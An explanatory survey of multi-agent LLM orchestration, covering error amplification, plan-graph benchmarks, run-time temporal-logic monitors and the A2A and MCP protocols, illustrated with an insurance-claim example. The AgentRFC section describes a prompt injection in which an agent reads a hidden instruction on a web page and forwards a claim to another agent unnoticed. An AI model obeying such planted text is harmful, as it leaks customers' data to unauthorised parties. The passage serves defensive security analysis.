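Banu offers a mathematical explanation of why an orchestrator should limit errors. Suppose that n agents each do one part of a job, that each has a probability p of making an error, and that a single error spoils the result. The probability of failure is then

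1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is at most np. Dividing by p, the failure rate assumed for a single agent, gives an amplification of at most n. If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors before combining the parts, the probability that a given agent makes an error and the orchestrator misses it is p(1 − d), and the bound falls to n(1 − d).

Suppose the insurer's reader, checker and estimator each make a mistake in 10% of claims. If the orchestrator catches none of the mistakes, 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of the letters are wrong, an amplification of 2.71. If it catches half of them, the error rate falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, an amplification of 1.43.

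The result assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch an error in any part. The calculation leaves out the orchestrator's own errors, such as the wrong national park on Anthropic's list, and correct results that the orchestrator rejects by mistake. In the insurer's system, errors are not independent. If the reader gets the price wrong, the estimator's figure is wrong too, and the orchestrator may receive two wrong outputs that agree.

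The comparison with a single agent is a more basic problem. The bound assumes that the single agent fails with probability p on the whole job. But if one agent handled all three parts of the claim with the same 10% risk on each, it would also get 27.1% of the letters wrong. The factor of 2.71 would then come from the number of parts, not from dividing the work among three agents. An orchestrator that catches half the mistakes would still lower the rate to 14.3%.

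The measurements support only the prediction that unchecked teams amplify errors more than checked ones. Although 4.4 is about 26% of 17.2, Banu warns against concluding that the orchestrators caught the other 74% of errors. The measured values and the bound are different quantities, since the bound for an unchecked team of three agents is 3, far below 17.2.

The independent team was also unusually weak, and not a fair test of independent work, because it merged its agents' answers without comparing them. Agents that attempt the same question can at least vote. If three agents each have a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports results from another study, covering 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, in which one run was correct 67.0% of the time, a vote over five runs 74.7%, and a debate among five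 agents 71.5%. Voting is harder when the output is a report or a program. Even without comparing answers, the independent team did better on average on Terminal-Bench than any of the other three teams.

A second theoretical paper, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), explains why teamwork on a fixed budget sometimes improves agents' performance and sometimes makes it collapse. It cites the Google and MIT measurements as its main large-scale evidence, and Banu uses them as a consistency check. The two theories' agreement with these measurements is therefore not independent replication.

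*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes a more direct approach, measuring how each agent responds to an error in its input and combining these responses to predict how far the error will spread through a particular workflow. In its experiments, the method captured how strongly errors spread in different models and workflows relative to one another. To apply it, the insurer could give the checker a wrong date and the estimator a wrong price, and count how often each mistake reaches the letter.

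## HuggingGPT and its successors: checking the order of tasks and the flow of data

In the Google and MIT comparison, teams' performance fell most on the crafting tasks, where each step depended on earlier ones. An orchestrator has to identify such dependencies before it can follow them, and testers can check them only if they are written down. HuggingGPT, an early orchestrator built on a language model, recorded them in a form ordinary software could read.

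*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many of these models do a single job, such as detecting objects in a photograph. ChatGPT turned each request into a list of tasks. The plan below makes a new picture of "a girl reading a book" in the same pose as a person in an existing picture.

| Identifier | Task | Depends on | Inputs |
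|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detect the pose | −1 (nothing) | The image file e3.jpg |
| 1 | Create an image from a pose and a text | 0 | "a girl reading a book", and a placeholder for the output of task 0 |

The software then looked for models suited to each task and kept the most downloaded ones, and ChatGPT chose one of them based on their descriptions. Tasks that didn't depend on each other ran in parallel. Before task 1 started, the software replaced the placeholder with the pose that task 0 had produced.

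The plan records the dependency in two places. The "depends on" column sets the order of the tasks, and the placeholder determines which data the second task receives. If ChatGPT had written "e3.jpg" instead of the placeholder, both tasks would still have run in the right order, but the second would have received the original photograph instead of the pose.

A reasonable plan also didn't guarantee a good result. In a test on 130 requests with GPT-3.5 as the orchestrator, human experts passed 91% of the plans, but the system resolved only 63% of the requests.

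### Comparing a plan with a reference

Scoring plans automatically requires a reference plan for each request. For each of the 17,331 samples in *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) first randomly selected a small graph of connected tools, then had GPT-4 write a request that would need exactly those tools. The model being tested is given only the request and has to recover the graph.

The comparison uses three formulas, which apply equally to the graph's points (nodes) and its arrows (edges):

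precision = correct items in the plan / all items in the plan

recall = correct items in the plan / all items in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Node F1 measures whether the plan has the right tools, and edge F1 measures whether it has the right arrows between them. An arrow counts as correct only if both its ends match.

The reference plan for the insurer's claim has four arrows: two from the reader, to the checker and the estimator, and one from each of those to the letter writer. Suppose the orchestrator's plan omits only the arrow from the estimator to the letter writer. The plan still includes all four sub-agents, so node F1 is 1. Its three arrows are all correct, so edge precision is 1, but it has only three of the four reference arrows, so edge recall is 0.75. Edge F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or about 0.86.

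The letter may go out without an amount despite what looks like a good score, because the plan lets the writer start as soon as the checker has finished, without waiting for the estimator. If the checker takes 30 seconds and the estimator 50, the writer starts 20 seconds too early. When the estimator is faster, the letter may come out right, so the fault can go undetected through many tests.

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter score with its benchmark, WorfBench. WorfBench finds the largest group of subtasks that have exactly the same arrows among themselves in both graphs, and calculates precision and recall from the size of that group. One missing arrow therefore removes a whole subtask from the group. In the insurer's plan, the estimator and the writer can't both belong to the group, so it contains three of the four subtasks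 and the score is 0.75 (ignoring the start and end points that WorfBench adds to every graph).

| Plan | Node F1 | Edge F1 | WorfBench graph score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | The letter offers €4,300 |
| No arrow from estimator to writer | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | The letter may lack an amount |
| Extra arrow from checker to estimator | 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | The customer waits longer |

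Neither score distinguishes the harmful mistake from the harmless one, so a developer who wants to know whether a plan is safe to run has to check which arrow is wrong.

On both benchmarks, models were much better at listing subtasks than at connecting them. On TaskBench's Hugging Face tools, GPT-4 scored 81.5 out of 100 for the subtasks (nodes) and 54.7 for the connections between them (edges). On WorfBench, it scored 67.3 for putting the subtasks in a workable sequence and 52.5 for the graph. These models are now several generations old, so the gap between the scores matters more than the scores themselves.

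TaskBench also checks the flow of data by comparing the inputs the plan gives each tool with the correct ones. GPT-4 scored 77.3 for naming the right inputs and 60.9 when their values had to be right as well. The insurer needs this check too, because a plan could have all four arrows and still give the writer the wrong figure. If the writer got the €4,000 from the quote instead of the estimator's €4,800, the letter would offer €3,500.

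TaskBench's reference graphs also have faults. Three experts rated how well the graph fitted the request in 50 samples, and the average score was only 3.66 out of 5. One of the three tool sets, which covers everyday services such as shopping and web search, has 40 tools and allows an arrow in each direction between every two of them (40 × 39 = 1,560 arrows). The tools themselves therefore don't determine their order, and a model can get it right only if the request states it.

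### When several orders are right

The main objection to such comparisons is that a task can often be done in more than one way. *DynSTEER* (2026) argues that matching a run against a single reference path penalises legitimate strategies. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse maps, includes a strict measure that counts the share of steps matching the reference before the first difference. If the insurer's reference lists the checker before the estimator and a run calls them in the opposite order, only the first of the four steps matches and the run scores 25%, even though its order is equally good. GeoAgentBench therefore also reports two looser measures, one that ignores order and one that tolerates extra steps.

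One solution is to compare the run with a partial order, which fixes the order of two subtasks only when one needs the other's output. Qiao and colleagues generate the valid sequences from the reference graph and score the plan against the one it matches best. *C^3-Bench* (2025) arranges the valid sequences in a tree and removes branches as the agent acts, so a run fails only when no valid continuation matches. *M^3-Bench* (2025) includes a score that counts swapped steps only when one depends on the other.

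Partial orders handle harmless reordering well, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Four independent subtasks can be ordered in 24 ways, and Qiao and colleagues stop at 20 sequences. A partial order also assumes there is only one sensible set of subtasks. If a single agent checked the policy and estimated the damage in one step, its plan would lose points even if the letter was perfect.

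Another approach is to check only the final state, such as the amount in the letter and the entry in the claims database. This accepts any route to the right result, including unacceptable ones. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examines customer service runs that passed such a check and measures the share of the agent's changes to records that were made without first doing a look-up required by company policy. For an ordinary agent, the share was 25.4% in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. The paper's system, which guides the agent through the whole workflow, reduced these shares to 15.6% and 34.7%.

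The insurer's equivalent is a letter that offers €4,300 on a claim that happens to be covered, although no agent checked the policy. The final state is correct, but the same system would also pay the next claim, even if the policy didn't cover it.

The remaining option is to set rules about which steps must come before others. The insurer can require an estimate and a policy check before any offer and leave everything else open. Under these rules, the checker and the estimator can run in either order, or a single agent can do both jobs if it records both results. But somebody has to think of each rule, and a fault that no rule covers goes unnoticed.

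### Checking a rule while the system runs

Engineers usually write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before or after something else. The insurer's rule could be

G(letter(c) → P estimate(c))

G means "at every step" and P means "at some earlier step". The rule says that whenever the writer sends an offer for claim c, the estimator must already have returned an amount for claim c. A monitor, which is ordinary software and not a language model, checks it against the trace as the events arrive. Suppose the system is handling two claims at once:

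| Step | Event | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reader returns the facts of claim A | Nothing to check |
| 2 | The reader returns the facts of claim B | Nothing to check |
| 3 | The estimator returns €4,800 for claim A | Adds A to the list of estimated claims |
| 4 | The writer tries to send the letter for claim B | B is not on the list, so it blocks the letter |
| 5 | The writer tries to send the letter for claim A | A is on the list, so it lets the letter go |

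The rule needs the claim number. If it required only that some estimate come before a letter, the estimate for claim A would let the letter for claim B through. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes a rule language for agents that use tools, warns that naming a variable such as c isn't enough. The rule must also specify how each event's data has to match it.

An estimate with the right claim number may still be out of date. If the plumber corrects the quote after the estimator has finished, the old estimate still satisfies the rule. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, discusses the same problem in software development, where someone changes a program after it has passed its tests. Bollig's rule lets an agent add the change to the main code only if the test result and the security check both concern the current version.

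Bollig also deals with agents that run in parallel and receive each other's messages with a delay. A tester agent may find a new fault, but its message may not arrive before another agent makes a decision. A central log would show that the fault was found before the decision, though the deciding agent couldn't have known about it. Bollig's monitor therefore evaluates the rule using only the information that has reached that agent, and he proved with the proof checker Lean that it does so correctly. This makes the rule enforceable, but it doesn't make the decision safe, because the faulty code still gets through.

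Some rules can't be enforced in advance. A monitor can block a letter that comes too early, but it can't detect a violation of "every claim eventually gets a letter" until the run ends. In practice the insurer would set a deadline.

If the plan is known beforehand, software can also check it for faults before anything runs. It could find the insurer's missing arrow by testing whether the estimator's output has any path to the writer. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool of this kind, which found all the structural defects planted in a set of 18 workflows. Real faults are less visible in the graph. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), checks on the graph's shape found only half of the known bugs, and adding information about how each step behaves raised the share to 84%. The arrows would not reveal one bug the tool discovered, in which a counter that should have stopped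 a sub-agent after repeated failures kept resetting to zero.

### Two experiments with run-time rules

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) tests such rules on a small orchestrated system from a Google tutorial. A main agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two sub-agents. Under one rule, after control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be the greeting and the one after that must return control to the main agent.

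All ten runs obeyed the rules when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three out of ten broke them when the two sub-agents used a small Llama 3.2 model. In one of these, the greeting agent said hello, tried to hand control to itself, and told the user that it had no access to current weather conditions. The monitor reported the event at which the sequence went wrong, without interpreting the text.

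Ten runs is a small sample, since a system that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of ten clean runs. The rule is also stricter than necessary, because it would flag a greeting agent that looked up the customer's name first.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran a much larger test, with seven models and 360 runs per model in each setting. The tasks followed 12 patterns, such as processing every item in a list or choosing between two branches, and needed 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had neutral names such as "tool_a".

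Order was the weakest point of every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B scored fairly high for following the rules (0.87 out of 1), but only 43% of its answers were right. Testing only the answers or only the procedure would have missed one of these problems.

The 15% probably overstates how badly DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, though, because Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules for each task from one correct run. They note that models often made several calls at once where that run made them one after another. If those calls didn't depend on each other, the models broke the rule without doing anything wrong. The objection to single reference paths therefore also applies to rules generated from a single path.

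They also tried enforcing the rules during the run. In one setting, the monitor blocked an offending call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the two that already complied well. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average, which also suggests that many of the violations were harmless. In a stricter setting, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models complied less than they did without enforcement.

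Stopping a run can also do damage. If the monitor ends the run after the insurer's system has transferred the money but before it has sent the letter, the customer gets a payment and no letter. Elkoussy and Perez say the right response (warn, block, undo or call a person) depends on the task.

### Choosing the arrangement from the graph

A plan graph can also help decide which tasks to run at the same time. In the insurer's case, suppose the reader takes 20 seconds, the checker 30, the estimator 50 and the writer 10. The claim takes 110 seconds if they run one after another, but 80 seconds, or 27% less, if the checker and the estimator run at the same time. Qiao and colleagues calculated time savings of between a fifth and a third for tasks that call online services.

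Yu (2026), in *AdaptOrch*, turns this into an algorithm. A language model splits the task and rates each arrow for how much context the two subtasks share: 0 for none, 0.3 for weak, 0.7 if one's output is the other's direct input, and 1 if they have to fit together closely. The algorithm then works out the width of the graph, which is the largest number of subtasks that don't depend on each other, and the coupling, which is the average rating of the arrows. It applies the first of these rules that fits:

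- If there are no arrows, run everything in parallel.
- If the width is 1, run everything in sequence.
- If coupling is above 0.6 and there are more than five subtasks, have a lead agent delegate and reconcile the work (the hierarchical arrangement).
- If the width is more than half the number of subtasks and coupling is at most 0.6, run everything in parallel.
- Otherwise, divide the graph into layers, and run each layer in parallel and the layers in sequence (the hybrid arrangement).

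The insurer's graph has four subtasks, a width of 2 and a coupling of 0.7. None of the first four rules fits, so the algorithm chooses layers, with the reader in the first, the checker and the estimator in the second, and the writer in the third. This choice is right, and would still be right with the arrow missing, because the writer would remain in the third layer and receive everything from the earlier ones.

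The fourth rule is more dangerous, because it can override arrows. Suppose a larger claim has a reader, four assessors and a writer. The model rates the four arrows from the reader as weak (0.3) and the four arrows to the writer as direct inputs (0.7). The average is 0.5 and the width is four out of six, so the algorithm runs everything in parallel. The writer then starts at the same time as the assessors whose results it needs. Using the strongest arrow instead of the average would avoid this.

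Yu reports gains of 12 to 23% over "static single-topology baselines", meaning systems that always use the same arrangement. The results show that these percentages are relative gains over the best single model. The other comparisons are less flattering:

| Benchmark | AdaptOrch | Best single model | Best fixed arrangement | One model voting, similar token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.6 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 51.5 |
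| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 53.1 | 46.2 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 76.4 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

AdaptOrch beats the best fixed arrangement by 2.8 to 4.5 points, but it beats a vote among several answers from a single model by only about one point. Voting uses the same number of tokens and no plan graph, and it achieves nearly 90% of AdaptOrch's gain over a single answer. The tests used small, old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

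Some evidence suggests that the graph itself matters. AdaptOrch gained 12.6 points on tasks with many independent parts and 3.8 on chains, which fits the difference that Kim and colleagues found between financial research and crafting. But Yu gives conflicting figures for how often the algorithm chose the hybrid arrangement. The share is about 15% in the count behind the algorithm's reported 81% agreement with an exhaustive search, but about half elsewhere.

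In *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, presented at workshops of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Paul and Nandy (2026) aim to reduce cost rather than improve accuracy. When a request arrives, their system, OrchestRAte, analyses the graph and picks the arrangement with the lowest weighted sum of cost and time. Subtasks can run in sequence, in parallel or in a hierarchy. The hierarchy suits graphs that separate into clusters of dependent subtasks, and it gives each cluster its own sub-orchestrator. The choice depends on the depth of the dependencies, the relative costs of the agents and how much can run in parallel. Making this choice requires no language model and takes less than 1% of the response time.

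Compared with always working in sequence, OrchestRAte cut costs by 33% in document processing, 28% in compliance review and 42% in sorting incident reports. Quality fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Always working in sequence is an easy baseline to beat on the two mostly parallel workflows. Always working in parallel would be a fairer baseline for them, and Paul and Nandy recommend it when all subtasks are independent and speed matters most.

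They also suggest limiting the orchestrator to about 15% of all tokens, because beyond that the overhead of coordination cancels out the savings from good planning. If a claim takes 20,000 tokens, the insurer's orchestrator could use 3,000 of them for planning, delegating and combining. The limit comes from three workflows, so it is a starting point for measurement.

Both methods also rely on the arrows being right. If the plan omits the arrow from the estimator to the writer, the two look independent, and in the fastest schedule for that graph the writer doesn't wait for the amount.

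## The Agent2Agent protocol and its compatibility tests

An insurer that runs all its own sub-agents can set the format of every message and monitor every step. It loses much of this control if it replaces its damage-estimating agent with one from another company, which has its own software, model and release dates. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that defines how an orchestrator finds an agent someone else built, gives it a task, follows its progress and collects the result.

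Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it in June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A in August. The first stable version came out on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. More than 150 organisations support A2A, including competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

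### The Agent Card

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card at a fixed address on its company's website. The card is a file in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. An invented card for the outside estimator might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and description | Home damage estimator, for water and fire damage |
| Skills | "Estimate repair costs", with tags and sample requests |
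| Capabilities | Live updates: no. Notifications: yes |
| Interfaces | JSON-RPC with version 1.0, then JSON-RPC with version 0.3, each with a web address |
| Security | How a client has to log in |

The orchestrator uses the skills listed on an agent's card to decide whether the agent suits a subtask. The agent must also behave consistently with the capabilities declared on the card. If the card doesn't offer notifications, for example, the agent has to answer a request for them with a specified error.

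Each interface combines a version of the protocol with one of three bindings (JSON-RPC, gRPC or HTTP+JSON), which are ways of sending the same requests over a network. All three bindings have to offer the same functions. The card lists the interfaces in order of preference, and the client (here the orchestrator) uses the first one it supports. The client also has to state the protocol version in every request, or the agent treats the request as using the older version 0.3.

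*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* describes a test of compatibility between the two versions. The tester paired an old and a new client with an old server, a new server, and a new server in compatibility mode. Five of the six pairings worked. The old client failed with the new server when compatibility mode was off, the default setting. Version 1.0 had moved the agent's web address to a different place in the card, so the client couldn't find it and stopped before sending a message. According to Ghumare's guide, an old client in this position gets an error explaining that the agent doesn't support its version, but this client stopped too early to receive one. The test agent only returned a fixed greeting, so the five successes don't show that longer tasks would also work.

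An attacker can copy a card and change only the web address, which would send the insurer's claims to the wrong agent. Version 1.0 therefore specifies how a company can sign its card and a client can verify the signature. As Ghumare points out in the guide's second part, a valid signature proves that nobody has altered the card. The insurer still has to decide whether to trust the company that signed it.

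### An estimate from outside

Microsoft (2026) advertises that developers using its agent software can replace a local agent with a remote A2A agent without changing the code that calls it. If the insurer does this with its estimator, the orchestrator sends the outside agent a message, which can contain text, files, web addresses and structured data. The outside agent can reply at once with another message, or open a task for work that takes longer. A task has an identifier, a state and a history, and its output is called an artifact.

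In the burst pipe claim, the orchestrator passes on the plumber's price but forgets to mention that it excludes tax.

| What happens | State of the task |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator reads the card and sends the date, the photographs and a price of €4,000 | SUBMITTED |
| The estimator starts work | WORKING |
| The estimator asks whether the price includes tax | INPUT_REQUIRED |
| The orchestrator replies, under the same task identifier, that it does not | WORKING |
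| The estimator returns an artifact with a loss of €4,800 | COMPLETED |

If the estimator had treated the price as including tax, it would have returned €4,000, and the customer would have received an offer of €3,500 instead of €4,300.

A2A gives such questions a standard form, but the insurer still has to program the orchestrator to recognise the INPUT_REQUIRED state and find the answer. Here the answer is in the document reader's output. If the estimator's question were how long the water had been running, the orchestrator would have to pass it to the customer.

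A similar state, AUTH_REQUIRED, pauses a task until the agent receives a login or a person's approval. The state doesn't grant permission for anything, and an approval for one step doesn't automatically cover later ones. A task can also end as FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED. (The ninth state, UNSPECIFIED, is a technical placeholder.)

A finished task accepts no further messages. If the plumber corrects the estimate the next day, the orchestrator has to open a new task, but it can reuse the context identifier to show that both tasks belong to one conversation. Because the two estimates then have different task identifiers, it is easier to write a rule that blocks a letter based on the old estimate.

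By default, the orchestrator's request stays open until the task ends or pauses. That works for a five-second estimate, but not for one that needs a surveyor to visit the house. For long tasks, the orchestrator can request an immediate reply with the task identifier. It can then check the task's state periodically, keep a connection open for live updates, or register a web address for notifications. Notifications still work after a lost connection, but the protocol allows an agent to deliver the same one twice. If the insurer's system paid out whenever it received a "completed" notice, it could pay the customer €4,300 twice without either agent breaking the protocol.

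### A2A and MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The outside estimator might receive the claim through A2A and look up building prices through MCP. But the protocols' roles overlap, because a developer can also present a whole agent as an MCP tool, which the orchestrator then calls as it would a database search.

*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the same system, one built with MCP and the other with A2A. In both, an orchestrator asks one agent to turn a description, for example of a library with books and authors, into a formal data model. A second agent checks the model's syntax, and a third checks whether the model matches the description. If either finds a fault, the orchestrator sends the model back to the first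 agent with the checker's comments. The team validated both versions on 30 prompts and then compared the code.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of building block used for coordination | 4 | 10 |
| Stages in each delegation | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements met, out of seven | 5 | 6 |

The MCP version only had to open a connection and call a tool. The A2A version also had to find the agent, create a task, follow its states, pass on the artifact and handle its completion. That took 51% more code, though some of it added features the MCP version lacked, such as a shared task record with status updates. Both figures come from one team's programs, so a different team might find a larger or smaller gap.

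Both protocols met the requirements for finding agents, sending multi-part messages, asynchronous communication, mixing programming languages and controlling access. They only partly met the requirement for observing agents, because neither has an identifier that links all subtasks to the main task.

A2A and MCP differed on conversations over several turns, which A2A supports and, in the comparison, MCP does not. Predoaia and colleagues judged this from the specifications, and none of their agents asked for clarification. MCP's lack of support is also less clear than the comparison suggests. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, note that MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool request input from a person while it is running. That might be enough for the question about tax, but the developer would still have to write the code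 that keeps track of the task and its history.

MCP looks like the simpler choice for an estimator that runs inside the insurer's own system and returns a figure in seconds. A2A makes more sense for an outside firm whose work may take days and raise several questions.

### Testing one agent and testing a chain

The A2A project has two test kits. The Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK) checks one implementation against the specification. A tester starts an agent's server and points the kit at it, and the kit sends requests and checks the replies. The kit separates mandatory from optional requirements and chooses tests according to what the Agent Card declares (a2aproject, *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*). The outside estimator's card offers notifications but not live updates, so the kit would test notifications and skip live updates. The final report rates the implementation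 on a scale from non-compliant to full-featured.

Two agents can each pass the compatibility tests and still be unable to communicate. If the estimator supports only gRPC and the orchestrator only JSON-RPC, each may follow every rule for its own binding, but they have no binding in common. Software kits can also differ in small ways that appear only when one kit receives another's messages.

The Integration Test Kit (ITK) tests for such problems by sending a message through a chain of agents (a2aproject, *ITK*, 2026). The test program gives the first agent an instruction that contains the instructions for all the later agents, nested one inside the next. Each agent unpacks its own instruction, reads the next agent's card, and forwards the rest. When the last agent has finished, the replies travel back along the chain, and the test program checks the record of the route.

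An algorithm plans the route so that it covers every connection in each direction exactly once. Suppose a developer wants to test a new version of a software kit (N) with the stable Python kit for version 1.0 (P) and the Go kit for version 0.3 (G). Three agents have six directed connections, and this route covers them all:

N → P → N → G → P → G → N

Repeating the route with each of the three bindings gives 18 handoffs. Six agents would need 30 connections and 90 handoffs. If N can read P's messages but P can't read N's, the test fails at the first arrow. A test of N alone might have missed this.

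Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*, the announcement of the official Java kit, reports that work with the ITK led the developers to fix several faults, including one that lost live updates when an agent sent them in quick succession. For the insurer, a lost update could be the question about tax. The announcement also reports that the Java kit conforms to the TCK on all three bindings, but not whether it did before these repairs. If it did, the ITK found faults that the TCK had missed.

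The ITK had large gaps in May 2026. It had stable test agents only for Python and Go. It could test ordinary messages, live updates, notifications and reconnecting to a task. None of these tests had an agent pause and ask for missing data, so the insurer's exchange about tax could fail between two kits that passed them all. The ITK's developers still planned to add tests of error messages, the contents of Agent Cards, and updates that arrive before the task they belong to.

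### How many live agents comply

Both test kits mainly serve people who write software kits, and a company can still make mistakes when it uses a sound software kit. According to UltraSkye (2026), in *a2a-compliance*, the A2A maintainers had reported by May 2026 that compliance among live endpoints (the addresses where agents receive requests) was "near zero". UltraSkye cites the maintainers' issue 1755 but gives no count, and uses the finding to promote a competing test tool for companies that run agents.

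In July 2026, Lane looked for Agent Cards on the websites in a large catalogue of programming interfaces (*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, 2026). Of the 20,185 sites that responded, 65 (about 0.3%) had a card. Ten of the 65 passed all of Lane's checks of the card's structure, 14 had minor faults and 41 had serious ones. Fifteen cards were at an old address where a client for version 1.0 wouldn't look.

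The count of ten is probably too low. Lane meant to check cards against version 1.0, but the checks appear to follow the layout of version 0.3. They penalise cards for listing their "supportedInterfaces" and for having no web address at the top level, both of which are correct in version 1.0. Lane also found that 40 cards didn't declare a protocol version, but version 1.0 puts that declaration inside each interface. Some of the 41 cards that failed may therefore be valid. Other faults are real under either version, such as the 12 cards whose skills aren't in a list.

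Even a valid agent card doesn't guarantee a working A2A agent. Some of the ten cards that passed advertised MCP servers, which don't communicate through A2A. The survey suggests that few companies in the catalogue offer A2A agents to the public, but it can't show how many use the protocol privately, because agents that run only on internal networks wouldn't appear in it.

### AgentRFC: broken rules and missing rules

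An implementation can follow every rule in a specification and still be unsafe if the specification lacks an important one. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) look for both missing rules and implementations that break existing ones. They collect the rules in a protocol's documents, note whether each is a requirement, a recommendation or an option, and translate them into a formal model. A program then checks every state that a small version of the system can reach for violations of a security principle. When it finds a violation, it outputs the steps that led there, which Zheng and Zhang can repeat on real software.

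Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols, including A2A and MCP, against 11 principles and found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. They chose the principles themselves, so a violation doesn't always mean that developers broke a protocol's own rules. MCP's reference software did break its standard, which requires servers to clean the output of tools before returning it. A2A, by contrast, doesn't limit what rights an agent may pass on, which Zheng and Zhang consider a gap in the design. If the insurer lets the estimator see the photographs for one claim, nothing in the protocol prevents the estimator from telling a subcontractor that it may read the customer's whole file.

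Problems can also arise where two protocols meet. For example, the estimator might look up building prices through MCP and receive a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the claim to another agent. The estimator may then follow the instruction and delegate the claim through A2A. A tester who examines only the A2A messages would see a normal delegation. In models of five such protocol combinations, 20 of 21 safety conditions failed. None of the protocols has security rules for the software that connects it to another, which makes the high failure rate less surprising.

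These results are preliminary. Any violation found is real within the model, but the models contained only two or three agents, so finding no violation is only weak evidence that larger systems have none. Zheng and Zhang have also withheld details of some findings until the affected developers can respond.

### The same field with different meanings

A tester can check that an artifact has a field called "amount" and that it contains a number. Suppose the outside estimator always fills that field with the sum the insurer should pay, which is the loss minus the deductible. The insurer's letter writer treats the figure as the whole loss and subtracts the deductible again. The customer then loses €500, although both agents conform to A2A and the task ends as COMPLETED.

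| What the estimator means by "amount" | Value | Offer in the letter | Underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with tax, before the deductible (as the insurer expects) | €4,800 | €4,300 | none |
| Loss with tax, after the deductible | €4,300 | €3,800 | €500 |
| Loss without tax, before the deductible | €4,000 | €3,500 | €800 |
| Loss without tax, after the deductible | €3,500 | €3,000 | €1,300 |

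Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, find this weakness throughout the field. They divide the work of 18 protocols into a communication layer that delivers messages, a syntactic layer that structures them and a semantic layer that ensures a shared meaning. Most of the protocols handle the first two increasingly well but do little about the third. In their example, a human travel agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" would ask which Springfield the customer meant, but the protocols can deliver and parse the instruction without resolving the ambiguity.

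An A2A agent can ask such questions through the INPUT_REQUIRED state, so Yuan and colleagues' claim that current protocols have no built-in mechanism for them is too strong for A2A. However, the estimator asks only if it detects that something is unclear. It asked about tax because the information was missing, but it wouldn't ask what "amount" means because it wouldn't detect any ambiguity.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits A2A with "a common semantic model", but in the same press release Luca Muscariello of Cisco calls it "the syntactic layer" and hopes for richer semantics. Muscariello's description seems more accurate. A2A gives agents shared definitions of its own terms, such as a task, a message and a completed state, but it doesn't define what an "amount" is in an insurance claim. It also gives skills no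 formal meaning, so a language model or the developer's own rules still have to decide whether "Estimate repair costs" covers a burst pipe.

KQML and FIPA were designed to supply more of this meaning, but Yuan and colleagues note that their detailed vocabularies took a lot of effort to maintain and were often too rigid for open-ended work. A full vocabulary for every subject would probably have the same problems today, even if language models can handle some variation in wording.

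The insurer needs a much smaller vocabulary, covering only the fields it exchanges with the estimator. It could replace "amount" with "loss including tax, before deductible" and require the estimator to use that field. It could also send test claims with known answers. The burst pipe works well as a test because the four readings in the table give four different values. A claim with a deductible of €800 would work poorly because the tax on €4,000 is also €800. The loss without tax and the loss with tax after the deductible would both be €4,000, so the test wouldn't show which one the estimator had used.

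Such a test finds differences in meaning only for the fields and cases it covers. It also can't show that the estimator's later reports are true.

### Decisions that several agents make together

A2A can carry agents' opinions as text or data, but it has no standard message for a vote or an objection. Suppose the insurer sends a large claim to an estimator, a fraud checker and a legal agent, and wants all three to agree before it pays. If one objects, a person should decide, and the record should include the objection. The insurer has to define its own messages for this, and every outside agent has to support them.

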